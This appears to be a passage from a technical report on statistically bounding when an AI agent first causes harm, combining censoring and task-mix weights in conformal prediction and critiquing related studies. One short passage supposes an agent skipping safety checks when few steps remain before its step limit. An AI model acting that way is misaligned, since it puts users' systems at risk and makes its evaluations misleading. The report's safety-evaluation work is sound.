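With 1,000 test tasks and 5,000 logged ones, for instance, the pool might contain 100 long tasks from testing and 3,000 from deployment. The odds that a long task came from deployment are then 30, and multiplying by 1,000/5,000 gives the correct weight of 6. This factor, n/m, cancels in the algorithm, but without it the odds don't equal the ratio of densities.

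The classifier uses only covariates, so the developer can train it before anyone has checked the logs for harm. Large samples are available, at least to companies that run agents as a service. For example, Anthropic has published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people.

In the wing-section experiment, ratios estimated by logistic regression and by random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. In about 2% of cases, the random forests returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by clipping the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Clipping is risky for a bound on harm, because a task unlike anything in testing should get a bound of zero, and an infinite weight ensures that it does. Clipping caps the odds at 99, which may be too small a share of the total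 weight to force the bound to zero when the calibration set is large. The task would then get a positive bound based on runs that do not resemble it.

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, worked out what an error in the weights can cost. Their subject was predicting how a patient would have fared under a different treatment, which is also a covariate shift because treated patients differ from untreated ones. With an estimated ratio, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where

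$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_X}\left|\hat v(X) - v(X)\right|.$$

The inequality can fail unless the estimated weights are first rescaled to average one over the test distribution (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*). Δ is then the total variation distance between the deployment mix implied by the weights and the true deployment mix. This distance is the share of tasks that would have to change category to make the two mixes equal.

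If the developer thinks that deployment is half short tasks and half long ones, when it is really 40% short and 60% long, then Δ is 10 percentage points and a 90% target guarantees only 80%. The actual loss would be much smaller if harms occurred at an even rate. The developer would then report a bound of about 45 steps, which fails in 11.6% of deployment cases instead of the intended 10%. The guarantee is weaker because it must hold even if harm is certain for the tasks given too little weight and impossible for the rest. Ignoring the shift would make Δ 50 percentage points in this example.

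Lei and Candès also prove a form of double robustness. As with censoring weights, though, harms are probably too rare for a developer to rely on the model of harm times.

### Overlap

Weights can only change how much each existing test run counts. Overlap in the mix of tasks therefore requires every kind of task in deployment to have a positive probability of occurring in testing. For a kind with zero probability in testing, v is infinite. Lei and Candès point out that their guarantee still holds in this case because their method returns an infinitely wide interval. The equivalent here is a lower bound of zero, which is valid but uninformative.

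This protection works only if the estimated weight is infinite or very large. Logistic regression extrapolates from the tasks it was fitted to, so it gives finite odds to any task, however strange. A developer should therefore also list the kinds of task that appear in the deployment logs but not in the test suite, and set the bounds for those tasks to zero by hand.

If a classifier separates the two sets perfectly, they do not overlap. Every calibration run has a weight of zero, every deployment case has an infinite weight, and all the bounds are zero. The developer should check the separation on tasks that the classifier did not train on, since a flexible classifier can memorise its training data. A perfect score on new tasks may have a trivial cause, such as a directory name that only the test environment uses. The developer can drop that covariate, provided it has no bearing on harm.

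### Choosing covariates for an agent

A useful covariate is on record before the run starts, means the same thing in testing and deployment, and has some connection with harm. For an AI agent, X could include:

| Covariate | Possible connection with harm |
|---|---|
| Task type | Running commands can damage a system more easily than answering questions |
| Tools | A shell or an email account gives the agent more ways to do damage |
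| Permissions | Write access to live data makes mistakes harder to undo |
| Expected length | Long tasks may be riskier even in their early steps |
| User | Experts may give clearer instructions and grant wider access |
| Language | The agent may misread requests in less common languages |

The number of steps or tool calls is unknown at the start, so only a forecast of it can be a covariate. Labels such as task type contain errors. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, had language models sort developers' messages into 16 types, and pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average. They applied one classifier and one set of definitions to both benchmark tasks and real sessions, so that a difference in labelling would not look like a difference in tasks.

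Adding covariates makes it more plausible that the harm mechanism is the same in testing and deployment. Suppose long tasks lead to harm before step 50 in 30% of runs if the agent has permission to delete files and in 10% if it does not. Half of the long test tasks grant this permission, which gives the 20% average from before, but 90% of long tasks in deployment grant it. The true failure rate of a 50-step bound is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.54 × 30% + 0.06 × 10% = 17.6%. A developer who weights by length alone still gets 12.8%, and long tasks seem to have become more dangerous even though only the mix of permissions has changed.

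Pournaderi gives an extreme version in which two kinds of case are equally common in testing, but only one occurs in deployment. If the recorded covariates do not distinguish the two kinds, no shift is visible even though the distribution of outcomes has changed, so no weighting on those covariates can correct for the change.

Recording permissions solves the problem in the example but makes the weights more uneven. Long tasks with delete permission are 5% of the suite and 54% of deployment, so their weight is 10.8, and 50 runs now account for 54% of the total weight. With enough covariates, almost every deployment task has a combination of values that never appeared in testing. If the covariates are independent of each other, the mean squared weight (a measure of how uneven the weights are) is the product of the mean squared weights for each covariate. With ten covariates that each contribute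 a factor of 1.5, it is about 58.

Ideally, the weights use only the covariates that matter. Pournaderi proves that weighting on a reduced set of covariates gives coverage of at least 1 − α minus a "leakage" term, which measures how much the distribution of outcomes given the remaining covariates changes between testing and deployment. In the permissions example, the risk of a long task rises by 8 points and long tasks are 60% of deployment, so leakage for harm before step 50 is 4.8 points, which is the gap between 12.8% and 17.6%. Leakage is zero if the dropped covariates have no effect on harm given the remaining ones, or if their distribution given the remaining ones is the same in testing and deployment.

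In one of Pournaderi's simulations, with 500 calibration points, weighting on all covariates made 37.8% of the prediction sets infinite. Weighting on a single well-chosen summary of the covariates reduced this to 8.0%, with average coverage of 92.3% against a 90% target. The model q can still use every covariate. If it does, the weights need only the covariates that help predict q's errors.

Choosing the summary is harder for agents, because 38 harms in 1,000 runs are too few to show which of a dozen covariates matter. Developers will have to rely mostly on what they know about how harm arises. Keeping only some of the covariates that matter can also be worse than keeping none of them. In another of Pournaderi's examples, dropping two covariates causes no leakage because their effects cancel, but dropping only one of them causes leakage.

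### How test suites differ from real use

Measurements suggest that the mismatch is often larger than in the invented example, where the total variation distance between suite and deployment is 0.5. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several agent benchmarks with 76,155 real sessions on OpenClaw, an agent system that edits files and runs commands for its users. The distance between the mixes of task categories was 0.80 for SWE-bench (software issues from GitHub) and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). It was 1.0 for WebArena (websites) and OSWorld (desktop software), which means that these benchmarks had no category in common with the sessions.

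Shift weights cannot help at a distance of 1.0. They might help at 0.80 if SWE-bench contains at least a few tasks of every kind that users bring, but a collection of software issues probably doesn't. The sessions all came from employees of one organisation, and Lv and colleagues stress that a benchmark at a distance of 1.0 may still be realistic for other users.

They also built their own benchmark of 281 tasks from the sessions, and its distance was 0.27. One of its scores weights the success rate in each category by that category's share of real sessions, which is the same correction as a shift weight on task type. But they screened out unsafe requests and often had to drop or simplify tasks that needed credentials or private services. A harm test built this way might lack overlap with deployment on such tasks, where an agent can probably do more damage than on most others.

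Slinko and colleagues studied 4,782 sessions in programming tools made by JetBrains. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, but well under half of the messages in real sessions with at least three messages. The other messages were mostly requests to explain, plan, review or run code. Each SWE-Bench Pro task is a single message, whereas a third of the real sessions had three or more and a tenth had at least eight. When the researchers split each of 700 benchmark tasks into several messages, the agents' costs roughly doubled with no consistent change in success, so the form of a request can affect how long a run lasts even if the work is the same.

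The task mixes in three public collections of coding sessions also differed from the mix in the JetBrains data and from each other. A developer therefore can't reuse shift weights from another product, and should record the date of its own weights because usage changes. Lv and colleagues found only small changes in task mix between their main sample and a later one, but new tools or a new group of users could change the mix faster.

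Agents may also spread to work that hardly any benchmark covers. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of employment, while management and legal work made up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples. Employment shares don't measure agent use, but a company that sells an agent to law firms would have few relevant test runs to weight.

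Rare tasks have little influence on the bound, even when the task mix matches deployment perfectly. Slinko and colleagues recommend separate stress tests for requests that are rare but consequential, such as destructive commands. If such requests make up 0.1% of deployment, a 90% bound can hold on average and still fail on every one of them.

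## Multiplying the two weights

The previous section assumed that all 1,000 calibration runs had long limits. In the original example only 730 did, 720 on short tasks and 10 on long ones, so the developer has to correct for both early stopping and the change in task mix. The correct weight for a run is its censoring weight multiplied by its shift weight.

### The fixed cutoff

Let $p(x)$ be the density of the covariates over all test runs. A run with covariates x is usable with probability $G(c \mid x)$, the chance that its limit is at least c. Among usable runs, the covariates therefore have density $p(x)\,G(c \mid x)/P(C \ge c)$. In deployment their density is $v(x)\,p(x)$, by the definition of v. The ratio of the two is

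$$\frac{v(x)\,p(x)}{p(x)\,G(c \mid x)/P(C \ge c)} = P(C \ge c)\,\frac{v(x)}{G(c \mid x)}.$$

The factor $P(C \ge c)$ is the same for every run, so it cancels in the algorithm and leaves the combined weight $w(x) = v(x)/G(c \mid x)$.

The capped time, min(T, c), must also have the same distribution given the covariates among usable runs as in deployment. Selecting usable runs preserves this distribution if T and C are independent given X in testing, as with censoring weights alone, and moving to deployment preserves it if the harm mechanism stays the same. The usable runs then differ from deployment only by a covariate shift, so the weighted algorithm applies with w in place of v.

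In the example, the combined weights are 0.44/0.8 = 0.56 for a short run and 6/0.1 = 60 for a long one. The 720 short runs count as 400 and the 10 long runs as 600, so the estimate is

$$\frac{14.4 \times 0.56 + 2 \times 60}{400 + 600} = \frac{128}{1000} = 12.8\%,$$

which is the true failure rate of a 50-step bound in deployment. Either correction alone falls far short of it:

| Weights on the 730 usable runs | Share of total weight on long tasks | Estimated harm before step 50 |
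|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Censoring weight only | 10% | 3.8% |
| Shift weight only | 16% | 4.8% |
| Both | 60% | 12.8% |

Censoring weights make a long run count 8 times as much as a short one. Shift weights multiply that by 13.5, for a total of 108, so almost the whole estimate depends on two harms. The factors compound because testers chose few long tasks and cut most of them short. If testers had given long tasks more generous limits than short ones, the factors would have partly offset each other.

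The combined weight is a single ratio of densities, so a developer could also estimate it in one step by training a classifier to distinguish usable runs from deployment tasks. This avoids modelling the limits, but the estimate for long tasks is then based on very few runs. If a separate set of test runs happened to contain 7 usable long runs instead of 10, the estimated weight of a long run relative to a short one would be over 40% too high. A tester who set the limits by a known rule should use the known G and estimate only v, for which stopped runs are as informative as complete ones.

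Overlap now requires that each kind of task in deployment also occur in testing, and that some of those test runs have limits of at least c. A low enough c will always meet the second condition, as Candès and colleagues point out, but lowering c can't make up for a kind of task that the suite lacks.

Candès and colleagues also derive such a product for a medical problem. To predict how long patients would survive under a treatment, they use only treated patients with follow-up of at least c, and weight each by 1 / [P(C ≥ c | X) × P(treated | X)]. Moving from treated patients to all patients is a covariate shift, so 1 / P(treated | X) acts as a shift weight. The probabilities multiply only if treatment and length of follow-up are independent given the covariates. Otherwise, the first probability has to be P(C ≥ c | X, treated).

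### The varying cutoff and observed harms

For the varying cutoff of Gui and colleagues, v multiplies the weight of each run in both sums:

$$\hat\alpha(a) = \frac{\sum_i \dfrac{v(X_i)}{G(f_a(X_i) \mid X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i < f_a(X_i) \le C_i\}}{\sum_i \dfrac{v(X_i)}{G(f_a(X_i) \mid X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f_a(X_i) \le C_i\}}.$$

Dividing by G removes the effect of the limits, as before. The average of the terms in the numerator is then close to the test average of $v(X)\,P(T < f_a(X) \mid X)$, which equals the failure rate of the candidate bound in deployment. The average of the terms in the denominator is close to one.

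Unlike the fixed-cutoff algorithm, this method does not use the new task's own weight, so the developer has to set the bound to zero by hand when the task's shift weight is infinite.

The cap that Gui and colleagues place on their candidates also gives less protection when the two weights are multiplied. With 1,000 calibration runs, the cap keeps the estimated censoring weights at or below 6.9, but a shift weight of 6 raises the largest possible combined weight to about 41. Even if their coverage theorem extends to combined weights, its allowance for sampling error would exceed 100 percentage points with a weight that large, so the theorem would not guarantee any coverage.

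The estimate based on observed harms becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(X_i)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{T_i \le C_i,\; T_i < L(X_i)\}}{G(T_i \mid X_i)}.$$

Here constant factors in v no longer cancel. Suppose the developer estimates v with a classifier trained on 1,000 test tasks and 5,000 logged ones, and uses the classifier's odds without multiplying them by 1,000/5,000. The estimate is then five times too high, at 64% instead of 12.8%. With only 200 logged tasks, the same mistake makes the estimate five times too low, at 2.6%, and the bound looks safe. Dividing by the sum of $v(X_i)$ over all n runs, including stopped ones, cancels the constant factor.

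### Only the test limits matter

The weights depend on deployment only through its task mix, and G describes the limits in testing. An operator can therefore set the deployment limit at 1,000 steps or 20 without recalculating the bound. A short limit in deployment may prevent a harm but can't make one happen sooner.

This requirement is weaker than the one in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (Shin, Lee and Kang, 2025), which multiplies the two weights to build two-sided prediction intervals for survival times. That paper assumes that the joint distribution of T and C given X is the same in both populations, but the derivation needs this only for the distribution of T given X. The difference matters for agents because testers set limits to save money and customers set them for their own reasons, so the distribution of C given X can differ between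 testing and deployment.

An agent that knows its step limit might act differently because of it, for example by skipping safety checks when few steps remain. T then depends on the limit, which breaks the independence assumption in testing and can change the harm mechanism in deployment. A tester could avoid this by telling the agent its deployment limit and stopping some test runs earlier without notice.

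### What is proved

If the weights are known and the developer fixes the cutoff without looking at the calibration runs, the combined bound has coverage of at least 1 − α for any number of calibration runs and any model q. This follows from a result by Tibshirani and colleagues for weighted exchangeable data. They call data weighted exchangeable if, after a weight for each observation is factored out of the joint density, what remains does not depend on the order of the observations. Independent draws from different distributions qualify if the ratios of their densities exist, and those ratios are the weights. The usable runs are independent draws from one distribution and the deployment case is a draw from another, so the result applies with w as the weight.

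The theorem gives only a lower limit on coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that, without further conditions, weighted prediction seems to have no counterpart to the 1/(n + 1) limit on excess coverage, because one observation can hold a large share of the total weight. A combined bound can therefore be valid but much earlier than necessary.

When the weights are estimated, the coverage floor of 1 − α − Δ from the previous section still holds, with w in place of v and the average taken over usable runs. Candès and colleagues prove this in an appendix for any target distribution of covariates. They also extend double robustness to this setting, but accurate weights now require good estimates of both v and G, unless their errors cancel.

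The theory is less complete for weights based on observed events. Yang and Zhao note that Shin and colleagues, who use these weights, give no coverage theorem for the combined weight. A theorem for known weights seems provable, since weighted exchangeability allows the weights to depend on the outcome as well as the covariates. The deployment case's own weight is then unknown in advance, because it depends on when the event will happen. Yang and Zhao replace this unknown weight with an upper limit in their work on censoring weights, which can only make the prediction set larger. The same substitution should work here, because v(x) is known before the run starts.

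Shin and colleagues instead argue that their prediction set is always a single interval. The set contains every candidate survival time t with a p-value above α, where the p-value measures how compatible t is with the calibration data. They reason that the p-value has a single peak as t varies, and that this remains true with shift weights because v doesn't depend on t.

Their proof has a gap because it relies on the sum of a single-peaked function and a rising one being single-peaked, which is not always true. The rising part comes from the new case's own censoring weight. Suppose the calibration weights sum to 10, and beyond some time no calibration score is as extreme as the new case's. If the new case's weight then rises from 1 to 2, the p-value rises from 1/11 to 2/12, or from 9% to 17%. At α = 10%, the interval then includes late times that the method had excluded. The lower end of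 the interval is unaffected because both parts of the p-value rise before the peak. Shin and colleagues recommend switching to a lower bound when the p-value behaves erratically at late times.

### How errors in the two factors combine

The relative errors in the two factors multiply:

$$\frac{\hat w(x)}{w(x)} = \frac{\hat v(x)}{v(x)} \times \frac{G(c \mid x)}{\hat G(c \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the developer believes deployment is half short tasks and half long ones, but it is actually 40% short and 60% long. The developer also believes 20% of long test runs had a limit of at least 100 steps, but only 10% did. The first mistake multiplies the relative weight of a long run by two-thirds and the second by one-half, so together they cut it to a third of its correct value.

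| Mistake | Weight of a long run relative to a short one | Share of total weight on long tasks | Estimated harm before step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 60% | 12.8% |
| Task mix | 72 | 50% | 11.0% |
| Limits | 54 | 43% | 9.7% |
| Both | 36 | 33% | 8.0% |

The developer would still reject a 50-step bound if they made only the first mistake, but the bound appears to meet the 10% target if they made the second or both. Δ, the share of weight on the wrong tasks, is 10, 17 and 27 percentage points in the last three rows, so the guaranteed coverage for a 90% target falls to 80%, 73% and 63%.

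Mistakes about the limits matter most where long runs are rare. Overestimating G by 0.1 lowers a weight by about a tenth when G is 0.8, but halves it when G is 0.1.

### Simulated survival times

Shin and colleagues tested the product of estimated weights on simulated survival times. They drew two covariates, x₁ and x₂, uniformly between 0 and 1, and set the logarithm of the survival time to 2 + 3x₁ − x₂ plus noise. The noise has the same distribution for everyone in the homoscedastic design and varies with the covariates in the heteroscedastic one. They used samples of 300 and 800 with censoring rates from 20% to 80%, and repeated each setting 500 times with a fresh test set of 100 cases. To create the shift, they resampled 25% of the test covariates with probability proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₂). They estimated the shift weights with a random forest.

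The comparison method, from Yi and colleagues, uses censoring weights only. In the homoscedastic design, with a 90% target and the shift present, coverage was as follows:

| Censoring rate | Both weights, n = 300 | Censoring weights only, n = 300 | Both weights, n = 800 | Censoring weights only, n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.61% | 91.86% | 90.00% | 91.64% |
| 40% | 90.19% | 90.11% | 89.80% | 90.44% |
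| 60% | 92.61% | 84.29% | 91.47% | 81.60% |
| 80% | 94.39% | 88.37% | 93.56% | 69.65% |

The heteroscedastic design gave a similar pattern. Coverage with both weights ranged from 89.03% to 95.97%, and coverage with censoring weights alone fell to 73.29% at n = 800 and 80% censoring. The only reported results without a shift are for n = 300. In those, both methods stayed close to or above the target, so unnecessary shift weights did little to reduce coverage.

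The last row is weaker evidence for the combined weight than it first appears, because the simulated shift is mild. The shift multiplies the frequency of each kind of case by between 0.34 and 2.5. The total variation distance between the two mixes is about 0.16, so the shift can change any given method's coverage by at most about 16 percentage points. A method that covers 69.65% of cases with the shift would therefore cover at most about 86% without it. At least part of the shortfall must have another cause, and the missing results for n = 800 without a shift would have shown how much.

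The interval lengths raise the same doubt. The method without shift weights doesn't use the test covariates, so the shift can affect its average length only by changing the mix of cases being averaged. In the homoscedastic design with n = 300 and 60% censoring, the average length is 98.16 without the shift and 37.53 with it. If lengths were proportional to typical survival times in the model, the shift would reduce the average only to about 72.

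In the heteroscedastic design, the length falls from 80.20 to 26.62, a factor of 3.01. The shift can reduce the average of any positive quantity by a factor of at most 2.95, so the two sets of results probably differ in something besides the shift. They may have been tuned differently, since Shin and colleagues warn that the older method is sensitive to the censoring threshold and the grid of candidate times.

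At the 80% censoring rate, follow-up is also too short for the weights to work. For nearly half of the covariate values, the latest censoring time comes before the median survival time (assuming the censoring times are on the log scale, as the stated censoring rates require). Most events in these cases can't be observed at any sample size, so no weight can represent them. The 93.56% coverage in this setting may be due more to wide intervals than to accurate weights, since the average length is 107.09 with both weights and 19.65 with censoring weights alone.

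A lower bound needs less follow-up than a two-sided interval, since only early events can violate it. The simulations would be more informative about time to harm if they counted survival times below the interval separately from those above it. The settings with 20% and 40% censoring avoid most of the follow-up problem, but the shift weight made little difference in those settings under the homoscedastic design. In the heteroscedastic design with 40% censoring and n = 800, the weight raised coverage from 86.81% to 89.14%, a modest gain that is easier to attribute to the correction.

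Shin and colleagues also divide by the total weight of the observed events, which does not suit agents because most runs never cause harm. The product of the weights still applies to agents.

### Breast cancer patients

Shin and colleagues then applied both methods to two groups of patients with breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They trained and calibrated on 1,546 patients from Rotterdam and tested on 686 from a German study, using seven covariates to predict the time until recurrence or death. Using both weights instead of censoring weights alone raised coverage from 83.61% to 93.31% and average interval length from 142 to 165 months.

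Those coverage figures include only patients whose recurrence or death was observed, about 300 of the 686. These patients tend to have shorter survival times, so the figures probably understate how often survival times fall above the interval and overstate how often they fall below it. For the lower ends of the intervals, Shin and colleagues could have computed upper and lower limits on coverage that include the censored patients, as Candès and colleagues did for Covid-19 patients.

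The two groups also don't fully overlap, because 81 of the German patients (11.8%) have grade 1 tumours and none of the Rotterdam patients do. The correct shift weight for these 81 patients is infinite, so a valid method would give them an infinite interval, or a lower bound of zero. Shin and colleagues clip the estimated weights to keep them finite, so these patients get ordinary intervals even though the calibration data include no one with their tumour grade. The higher coverage is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the weights corrected the shift.

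The censoring rates were 37% in Rotterdam and 56% in the German group, so stopping patterns probably differed between the two, whereas Shin and colleagues assume they were the same. This difference is not a problem for the combined weight, which needs only the Rotterdam censoring pattern.

### Estimating the failure rate of a fixed bound

A developer who already has a bound may only want to know how often it will fail in deployment. Ulichney and Coston (2026) study the general form of this question in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They estimate the average loss of a fixed prediction model in a new population when outcomes are known for only some cases in the old population and for none in the new one. Their main example is a hospital model whose outcomes are visible only for patients who received a test.

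To apply their result to time to harm, let the loss be 1 if harm comes before L(X) and 0 otherwise. Let D = 1 if a test run's limit is at least L(X), so that the loss is known. Then their formula for the average loss in deployment is

$$P_{\text{deployment}}(T < L(X)) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}\left[v(X)\,\frac{D}{P(D = 1 \mid X)}\,\mathbf{1}\{T < L(X)\}\right].$$

This is the combined weight with the bound as the cutoff. D must depend only on a run's limit. If the developer also set D = 1 for runs that had shorter limits but ended early in harm, D would depend on T and the formula would fail.

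Weighting the observed losses in this way is unbiased if the weights are correct. Ulichney and Coston reduce the damage from wrong weights by adding a model μ(x) of the expected loss, here the probability of harm before the bound. With n test runs and m logged deployment tasks, their estimator is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{deployment}} \hat\mu(X_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{testing}} \hat w(X_i)\,D_i\left(\mathbf{1}\{T_i < L(X_i)\} - \hat\mu(X_i)\right).$$

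The first term applies the model to the deployment logs. The second uses the test runs to correct the model's errors.

Suppose the model's estimate of the risk is 10% instead of 20% for long tasks but correct for short ones. The first term is then 6.8%. With correct weights, the second term adds 6 percentage points, which gives the true risk of 12.8%. If the weights on long tasks are half what they should be, the second term adds only 3 points, and the total is 9.8%. If the model were correct, the total would be 12.8% even with the wrong weights. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small if either error is small.

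Ulichney and Coston tested this on records from over 200,000 intensive-care admissions at US hospitals. They kept the real covariates of patients at one source hospital and several target hospitals, but simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true average loss. Older patients had a higher risk, and the simulation made outcomes less likely to be recorded as age increased. At the three hospitals with a different patient mix, the doubly robust estimator had the least bias. Estimators that corrected only one problem were biased, and so was the plain product of estimated weights.

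The advantage was smaller for total error, which combines bias and random variation. Correcting for covariate shift alone did about as well at one of the three hospitals, and correcting for missing outcomes alone did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. With real outcomes from four laboratory tests, the true loss was unknown, but the plain product gave relatively wide uncertainty intervals.

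Their guarantee is for large samples. The estimator is approximately normal if, among other conditions, the errors in the estimated weights and the loss model shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. An agent developer with two harms in ten usable long runs is far from having a large sample, and has little data to learn μ from for the tasks that matter most. The estimator also assesses a bound chosen in advance, so a developer who uses it as an audit needs runs that played no part in setting the bound.

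## When the combined weights leave too few effective test runs

With correct weights, the developer's method is right on average, but any single estimate, including this 12.8%, can be far off. Ten of the 730 usable runs carry 60% of the total weight, so the developer's 1,000 test runs give roughly the precision of 28.

### Counting effective runs

The figure of 28 comes from a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If the usable runs have weights $w_i$, their effective sample size is

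$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights this is simply the number of runs. If one run holds nearly all the weight, it is close to one.

| Case | Usable runs | Weight of a short run | Weight of a long run | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift weights only, every limit at least 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.44 | 6 | 265 |
| Censoring weights only | 730 | 1.25 | 10 | 471 |
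| Both | 730 | 0.56 | 60 | 28 |

The formula is a rule of thumb, but Tibshirani and colleagues found it worked well in their wing-section experiment. When they ran unweighted prediction on unshifted data, using only as many calibration points as the effective sample size, coverage varied from split to split about as much as it had with weights.

The developer's estimated failure rate of 12.8% has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 points if the estimate came from 1,000 complete runs on tasks drawn from deployment. There is a 38% chance that ten long runs contain at most one harm before step 50. In that case the estimate would be about 6.8% or lower, and a 50-step bound would appear to meet the 10% target comfortably.

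### How the two losses combine

Let n be the number of calibration runs, including those that stopped too early to use. A run with covariates X is usable with probability $G(c \mid X)$ and then has weight $w(X) = v(X)/G(c \mid X)$. If we give unusable runs a weight of zero, the average weight over all test runs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}\left[G \cdot \frac{v}{G}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}[v] = 1,$$

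and the average squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}\left[G \cdot \frac{v^2}{G^2}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}\left[v \cdot \frac{v}{G}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{deployment}}\left[\frac{v}{G}\right].$$

The last step holds because multiplying by v turns an average over testing into an average over deployment. The sum of the weights is therefore about n and the sum of their squares about n times the last average, so

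$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{deployment}}\left[v(X)/G(c \mid X)\right]}.$$

The denominator is the average combined weight of a deployment task. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 60 = 36.2, and 1,000/36.2 is about 28.

A developer might expect to find the joint loss by multiplying the separate ones. Shift weights alone leave 26% of the runs and censoring weights alone leave 47%, which would make 12%, or 125 runs. The true figure is less than a quarter of that. To see why, split the denominator into

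$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{v}{G}\right] = \mathbb{E}[v]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\right] + \operatorname{Cov}\left(v, \frac{1}{G}\right),$$

where all the averages are over deployment. The covariance is positive if the tasks that are more common in deployment than in testing are also the ones whose test runs were cut short. In the example, the terms are 3.8 × 6.5 + 11.7 = 36.2. The average of 1/G is also much higher than for censoring weights alone (6.5 instead of 2.1), because it now gives long tasks their share of deployment instead of their share of the test suite.

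If the limits are reversed, so that 10% of short-task runs and 80% of long-task runs had at least 100 steps, only 170 runs are usable, 90 short and 80 long. But the weights are now 4.4 for short tasks and 7.5 for long ones, and the covariance is −11.7 instead of +11.7. The effective sample size is 159, and the standard error falls to 2.7 points even though there are less than a quarter as many usable runs.

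Agent testing probably tends to leave too few effective runs. Long tasks are expensive, so testers have a reason both to include few of them and to stop them early.

The formula with deployment averages is also a safer check than Kish's original. Suppose the developer had only 200 calibration runs, 180 short and 20 long. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 long runs has a limit of at least 100 steps. The usable runs would then be about 144 short ones with equal weights, and Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of about 144, even though there would be no usable data on the long runs that make up 60% of deployment. Averaging the combined weight over the deployment logs instead gives an effective sample size of 200/36.2, or about 5.5. The developer must know G to calculate this average, as a tester who set the limits by a fixed rule would.

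### Bounds of zero

A small effective sample size makes the bound erratic. Large weights can also force it to zero, whatever the test runs contain. As with either weight alone, the bound is zero if the new task's own share of the total weight exceeds α:

$$\frac{w(x)}{\sum_i w(X_i) + w(x)} > \alpha.$$

The bound is zero when a task's weight w(x) makes up more than α of the total weight, including its own. The weights of the usable runs sum to about n, so this happens when w(x) is greater than about nα/(1 − α). In the example, a long task's share is 60/1,060, or 5.7%. It can get a positive bound at α = 10%, but at α = 5% its bound is zero even if no test run caused harm. With equal weights, 28 runs would have been enough for a positive bound at α = 5%, since the minimum is 19.

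| Miscoverage α | Runs needed for a positive bound, equal weights | Runs needed for a long task with weight 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 540 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,140 |
| 1% | 99 | 5,940 |

The last column counts all calibration runs, including the ones too short to use.

The effective sample size limits how common zero bounds can be. The average combined weight in deployment is n/n_eff, and by Markov's inequality the share of tasks whose weight exceeds nα/(1 − α) is at most about

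$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha\, n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

With 28 effective runs and α = 5%, at most 69% of tasks can get a bound of zero. The actual share is 60%, made up of all the long tasks. To lower the limit to 10% at the same α, the developer needs an effective sample size of about 190.

Average coverage does not reveal the problem, because a bound of zero never fails. Suppose the developer uses a crude model that makes the same guess for every task and sets α = 5%. Long tasks get a bound of zero. Short tasks get a bound at the earliest harm among the ten long runs, because that one harm has 6% of the weight, which is more than α. This harm usually comes before step 50, in which case the bound fails for at most 2% of short tasks. Coverage is then over 99%, well above the 95% target, but the bound is zero, and therefore useless, for most of the tasks users bring.

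At α = 10%, the bound is positive but depends on a single run. The new long task has 5.7% of the weight and one harm in a long run adds another 5.7%, which together exceed 10%. The bound for a long task is therefore the time of the earliest harm in ten runs. If that run had gone differently, the bound could have been much later. Candès and colleagues warn of this kind of instability when only censoring weights are used, because their method divides by G.

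### What determines precision

Two papers examine how far the coverage obtained from one calibration set can stray from the target when the weights are correct. The first is by Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. Earlier guarantees of this type depended on the largest shift weight, B. They treated m calibration runs as if there were only m/B of them. Pournaderi shows that the more fundamental quantity is

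$$K^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{testing}}[v^2] = 1 + \chi^2,$$

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (v − 1)² over testing. It is zero if the two task mixes are the same. The ratio m/K² is the effective sample size again.

In Pournaderi's running example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the target population, and the two populations are otherwise alike. Members of the subgroup have a weight of about 21, but K² is only 1.2. A guarantee based on the largest weight keeps 5% of the calibration set, whereas the effective sample size is 83% of it. Rare tasks with large weights therefore reduce overall precision only slightly.

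New cases from the subgroup can still get bounds of zero. With 300 calibration runs, the effective sample size in this example is 250, but a new case from the subgroup has 21/321, or 6.5%, of the total weight. This is more than α = 5%, so its bound is zero. A developer should therefore check the largest weights as well as the effective sample size.

Pournaderi also proves that K² sets a limit for any method that, like split conformal prediction, applies one common threshold to the scores. If the calibration set is large enough, then for some distribution of scores the miscoverage differs from α by at least

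$$0.18\sqrt{\frac{K^2\,\alpha(1 - \alpha)}{m}}$$

with a probability of at least one quarter. No cleverer choice of threshold can avoid this.

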